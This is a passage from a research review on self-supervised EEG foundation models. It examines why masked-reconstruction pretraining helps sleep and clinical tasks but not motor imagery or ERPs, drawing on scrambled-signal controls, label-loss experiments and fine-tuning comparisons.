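Scrambling the EEG changed EEGNet's scores by less than 0.03 on SSVEP, sleep and TUAB. On the two motor-imagery datasets, its scores fell from 0.440 to 0.168 and from 0.395 to 0.075, and on ERPs from 0.341 to zero. The tasks that gain least from pretraining are thus the ones that depend on the information scrambling removes. On ERPs, the encoders pretrained on real and on scrambled EEG did equally well only because both scored at chance.

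The table also shows that reconstruction quality is a poor predictor of task performance. The network pretrained on covariance alone reconstructed real EEG more than ten times as well as the one pretrained on spectra alone, but did worse on the tasks.

The result extends beyond REVE and masked reconstruction. Real and scrambled EEG were also about equally good for pretraining when the network predicted the features of hidden patches instead of the signal, when it was REVE's 69-million-parameter version, and when it trained five times as long. LaBraM, which is pretrained to predict learned codes, scored 0.249 after scrambled EEG, 0.234 after real EEG and 0.144 with random weights. *Probing Spatial and Spectral Grounding in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) describes the two models as processing frequency quite differently, since REVE reads only patches of the waveform, while LaBraM learns its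 codes from the strength and phase of each frequency.

The published encoders needed a separate test because they had been pretrained on real EEG and might have learned more from it. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues gave them scrambled versions of all 27 datasets and retrained the classifiers. If the gains from pretraining had depended on waveforms, they should have shrunk, but the average gain for each kind of task changed by at most 0.007. The test could detect a loss, because also removing the relations between electrodes lowered the SSVEP gain by 0.083. The encoders may still contain information about waveforms that these classifiers didn't use.

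### Adding labels and taking them away

The results with altered signals show that pretraining doesn't need natural waveforms, but they don't explain why it fails on motor imagery and ERPs. The architecture might be unsuitable, or hospital recordings might contain too little of the relevant activity. The label-loss experiment described earlier tests both possibilities by training the smaller REVE on the task's own recordings, with and without a label term in the loss.

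After about 4.1 million windows, counting repeats, the researchers copied the label-trained network and removed the label term from one version. Both versions then trained on another 8.2 million windows, in the same order and with the same patches hidden. The table gives κ on people whose data was not used to train the encoder or the classifier.

| Training | Motor imagery, at the split | Motor imagery, at the end | ERPs, at the split | ERPs, at the end |
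|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 0.074 | 0.065 | 0.005 | −0.003 |
| Reconstruction and labels throughout | 0.367 | 0.291 | 0.277 | 0.260 |
| Labels dropped at the split | 0.367 | 0.146 | 0.277 | 0.013 |

The same architecture and recordings can therefore support much better decoding than reconstruction alone produces. The classifier cannot explain the poor ERP scores, since the same kind of classifier scored 0.277 on features from the label-trained encoder. Labels improved scores much less on sleep staging (0.402 to 0.461) and TUAB (0.497 to 0.507), where reconstruction had already produced useful features.

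On motor imagery and ERPs, the reconstruction error of the label-trained networks was at most 0.74% higher than that of the networks trained on reconstruction alone. A network can therefore do nearly as well on the pretraining task whether or not it has learned anything about imagined movements.

When the labels were removed and reconstruction training continued, the networks lost most of what they had learned from the labels. On ERPs, the score fell from 0.277 to 0.094 within the first 250 of 4,000 further updates. By the end, the networks had kept 22% to 32% of their advantage on motor imagery and 2% to 14% on ERPs. Restarting the optimiser made little difference, and two other architectures, CBraMod and LUNA, also lost most of what they had learned on motor imagery.

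Aligning unlabelled pretraining windows with each cue or flash didn't substitute for labels. Reconstruction pretraining worked no better on these windows than on windows cut from the same recordings at regular intervals. Using 7.5 times as many aligned ERP windows improved reconstruction, but decoding stayed at chance.

The motor-imagery result may not be entirely about imagined movement. The windows run from half a second before the cue to 3.5 seconds after it, so if the cues look different, the encoder could also learn from the labels to recognise the brain's response to seeing each cue. The finding that reconstruction discards what the encoder learned from the labels would still hold.

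### Why reconstruction can ignore what a task needs

One common explanation is that squared-error loss favors the strongest frequencies in a signal. The total squared error of a reconstruction equals the sum of the squared errors at each frequency, up to a constant, so strong frequencies count for more. If EEG power falls with the square of frequency, the band from 1 to 4 Hz has about 16 times the power of the band from 8 to 13 Hz, which contains the rhythm that weakens during imagined movement. A network can then lower its loss much further by getting the slow waves right. *Spectral Considerations on Unsupervised Time-domain EEG Representation Learning with Deep Networks* (2026) found that autoencoders (networks that compress a signal and restore it) trained on squared error captured the strong slow activity but smoothed out brief fast events.

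This can't be the whole explanation. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues tracked reconstruction by frequency band and found that every band, including those that matter for movement, made 90% of its improvement in the first 7% of the standard training. Encoders trained with and without motor-imagery labels also restored the 8–30 Hz band equally well (0.551 and 0.553), although one scored 0.37 on the task and the other 0.07. The problem remained in REVE, which was trained on absolute error, a loss that weights large errors less than squared error does.

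A better explanation is that, in these tasks, knowing the label hardly helps to predict the hidden signal. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues gave the label to the best possible linear predictor of a hidden half-window and measured how much its error fell. They then calculated how large an artificial pattern planted in the signal would have to be to give the same reduction. The size was 0.15 standard deviations of the signal for sleep, 0.11 for clinical tasks, 0.03 for motor imagery and 0.015 for ERPs. Energy grows with the square of size, so the ERP pattern has about a hundredth of the energy of the sleep pattern. A sleep stage affects the whole window, while the response to a flash is a small, brief addition to much stronger ongoing activity. A nonlinear predictor might gain more from the labels, so these figures are a guide to how the tasks rank, not an upper limit on how much the labels can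 help.

One explanation for the small gains in the DNA studies was that hidden letters are hard to predict. But predicting hidden input well doesn't guarantee a gain. In EEG, the small REVE model restored hidden signal fairly well but learned nothing useful about ERPs.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-FM-Bench*, measured the mismatch more directly, using gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a small change of the weights alters a loss fastest. If g and h are the gradients of the reconstruction loss and the classification loss on the same recordings, their agreement is

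cos(g, h) = (g · h) / (‖g‖ ‖h‖)

When the agreement is 1, a step that improves reconstruction also improves classification as directly as possible. When it is 0, the step does nothing for classification to a first approximation, and when it is negative, the step makes classification worse. On most of the 14 datasets, the agreement was close to zero or negative. Values near zero are weak evidence by themselves, because two noisy directions among thousands of weights are almost always nearly perpendicular. The label-loss experiment is more convincing because it shows an encoder losing its ability to do the task.

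Masked reconstruction is also the most common objective among the models Liu and colleagues surveyed, so the mismatch could affect much of the field. Switching to another known objective doesn't obviously solve it. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues tried contrastive pretraining, which trains a network to give matching features to two distorted copies of the same window. It scored 0.22 on motor imagery, against 0.07 for reconstruction, but stayed at chance on ERPs. Most of the improvement remained when they pretrained on scrambled signals, so it still came largely from spectra and relations between electrodes.

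They recommend objectives that spectra and cross-spectra alone can't solve, but their own attempt at one had discouraging results. In a single run, they trained a network to tell real windows from scrambled ones that matched them in spectra, cross-spectra and range of values. The network learned to do this, even for new people, but it decoded motor imagery no better than reconstruction did (0.07), and ERPs remained at chance. An objective that depends on waveform shape may still ignore the particular shapes that a task needs. Adding a small label term worked and is more promising. Many task recordings already mark when each event happened, so developers could use those markers as weak supervision.

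### How far the conclusion reaches

The main results come from frozen encoders and depend partly on how the classifier uses their features. In the label-loss experiment, a classifier that kept separate features for each electrode scored 0.142 on motor imagery with an untrained encoder, 0.237 after reconstruction and 0.330 with labels. Reconstruction helped much more than it did with the standard classifier, although labels still improved the score further. Per-electrode features also made a difference for the 23 published encoders on clinical tasks. Once the classifiers received the classical features, the gain from pretraining fell from 0.119 to 0.035, which was a smaller drop than with the standard classifier.

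Some encoders are exceptions. With classical features in both arms, REVE kept a gain of 0.066 on ERPs, and LEAD, a model built to detect Alzheimer's disease, kept 0.058 on clinical tasks. These are the two largest remaining gains among more than 100 combinations of encoder and task type, so they are probably partly due to luck. REVE's gain also depends on how the classifier is trained. On one ERP dataset, its frozen weights beat random ones by 0.079 under one training procedure and did slightly worse than random under another. But among 652 pairs of encoder and dataset, the interval for the remaining gain was entirely above zero in 89 and entirely below in 67. Chance alone would produce about 16 of each, so pretraining sometimes adds to the classical features and sometimes hurts.

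The controlled experiments stop at 69 million parameters, about 23,000 hours of different recordings and 43 passes through them. Up to that point, scale didn't change which tasks gained. When the smaller REVE was pretrained on 22 to 23,164 hours, no task type gained more than another 0.012 beyond 222 hours. In EEG-Arena, the same version of REVE kept improving up to 30,000 hours when fully fine-tuned. The two results aren't directly comparable, because fine-tuning can benefit from pretrained weights in ways a small classifier can't detect, and the collections of recordings probably differed in variety too. A much larger model might also behave differently.

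Having fewer labels didn't increase the benefit. The average frozen gain was 0.063 with 32 labelled windows per class, 0.069 with 128 and 0.070 with all the labelled windows. These repeats, reported in an appendix, limited only the labels for the small classifier. In the label-loss experiment, the encoder still trained on the full set. In every case, the researchers used all the unlabelled training windows to standardise the features.

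With 32 labels per class, real and scrambled EEG were still about equally good for pretraining (0.237 and 0.230, against 0.045 for random weights). In supervised training, however, EEGNet did better on scrambled signals than on real ones for SSVEP (about 0.58 against 0.07), sleep and TUAB. The researchers drew a new scrambling for every batch, which gives the network more varied examples and may prevent overfitting. With so few labels, we therefore can't use EEGNet's scores to measure how much information scrambling removes.

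### Why fine-tuning benchmarks still report gains

Xiong and colleagues fine-tuned seven EEG foundation models and two general time series models. Pretrained weights generally beat random ones, and one of the clearest gains was on four-class motor imagery, where the frozen encoders gained little. In Xiong and colleagues' study, frozen encoders also did much worse than fine-tuned ones. Weak controls may explain some of the advantage of pretrained weights over random ones, since CSBrain tended to collapse when trained from random weights and the benchmark used one optimisation strategy for every task.

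Maye-Lasserre and colleagues' fine-tuning of REVE, described earlier, shows how the findings fit together. The table gives results for one dataset per kind of task, using all the labels.

| Task | Gain with frozen encoder | Gain after full fine-tuning | Pretrained REVE, fine-tuned (κ) | EEGNet from scratch (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor imagery | 0.053 | 0.120 | 0.379 | 0.395 |
| ERPs | 0.079 | 0.100 | 0.209 | 0.341 |
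| SSVEP | 0.232 | 0.174 | 0.896 | 0.894 |
| Sleep staging | 0.231 | 0.166 | 0.552 | 0.537 |
| Clinical (TUAB) | 0.284 | 0.264 | 0.586 | 0.532 |

Fine-tuning more than doubled the gain on motor imagery, probably because the encoder learned about timing from the labels and the pretrained weights made that easier. Similarly, Xiong and colleagues found that fine-tuning the pretrained LaBraM network mainly changed the layer that first turns the signal into features, while the attention layers stayed fairly stable. When they trained the network from random weights, every part changed a lot.

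The fine-tuned REVE still finished below EEGNet on motor imagery and well below it on ERPs, so here too pretraining helped but didn't produce the best model. Averages over many tasks make this harder to see because they include gains on sleep and clinical recordings that the other tasks don't share.

The gain from pretraining differs most between tasks when labels are scarce. With 32 labelled windows per class, fine-tuned REVE scored 0.389 on sleep staging and 0.345 on TUAB, against 0.264 and 0.110 for EEGNet. On motor imagery, however, REVE scored 0.019 against 0.147 for EEGNet.
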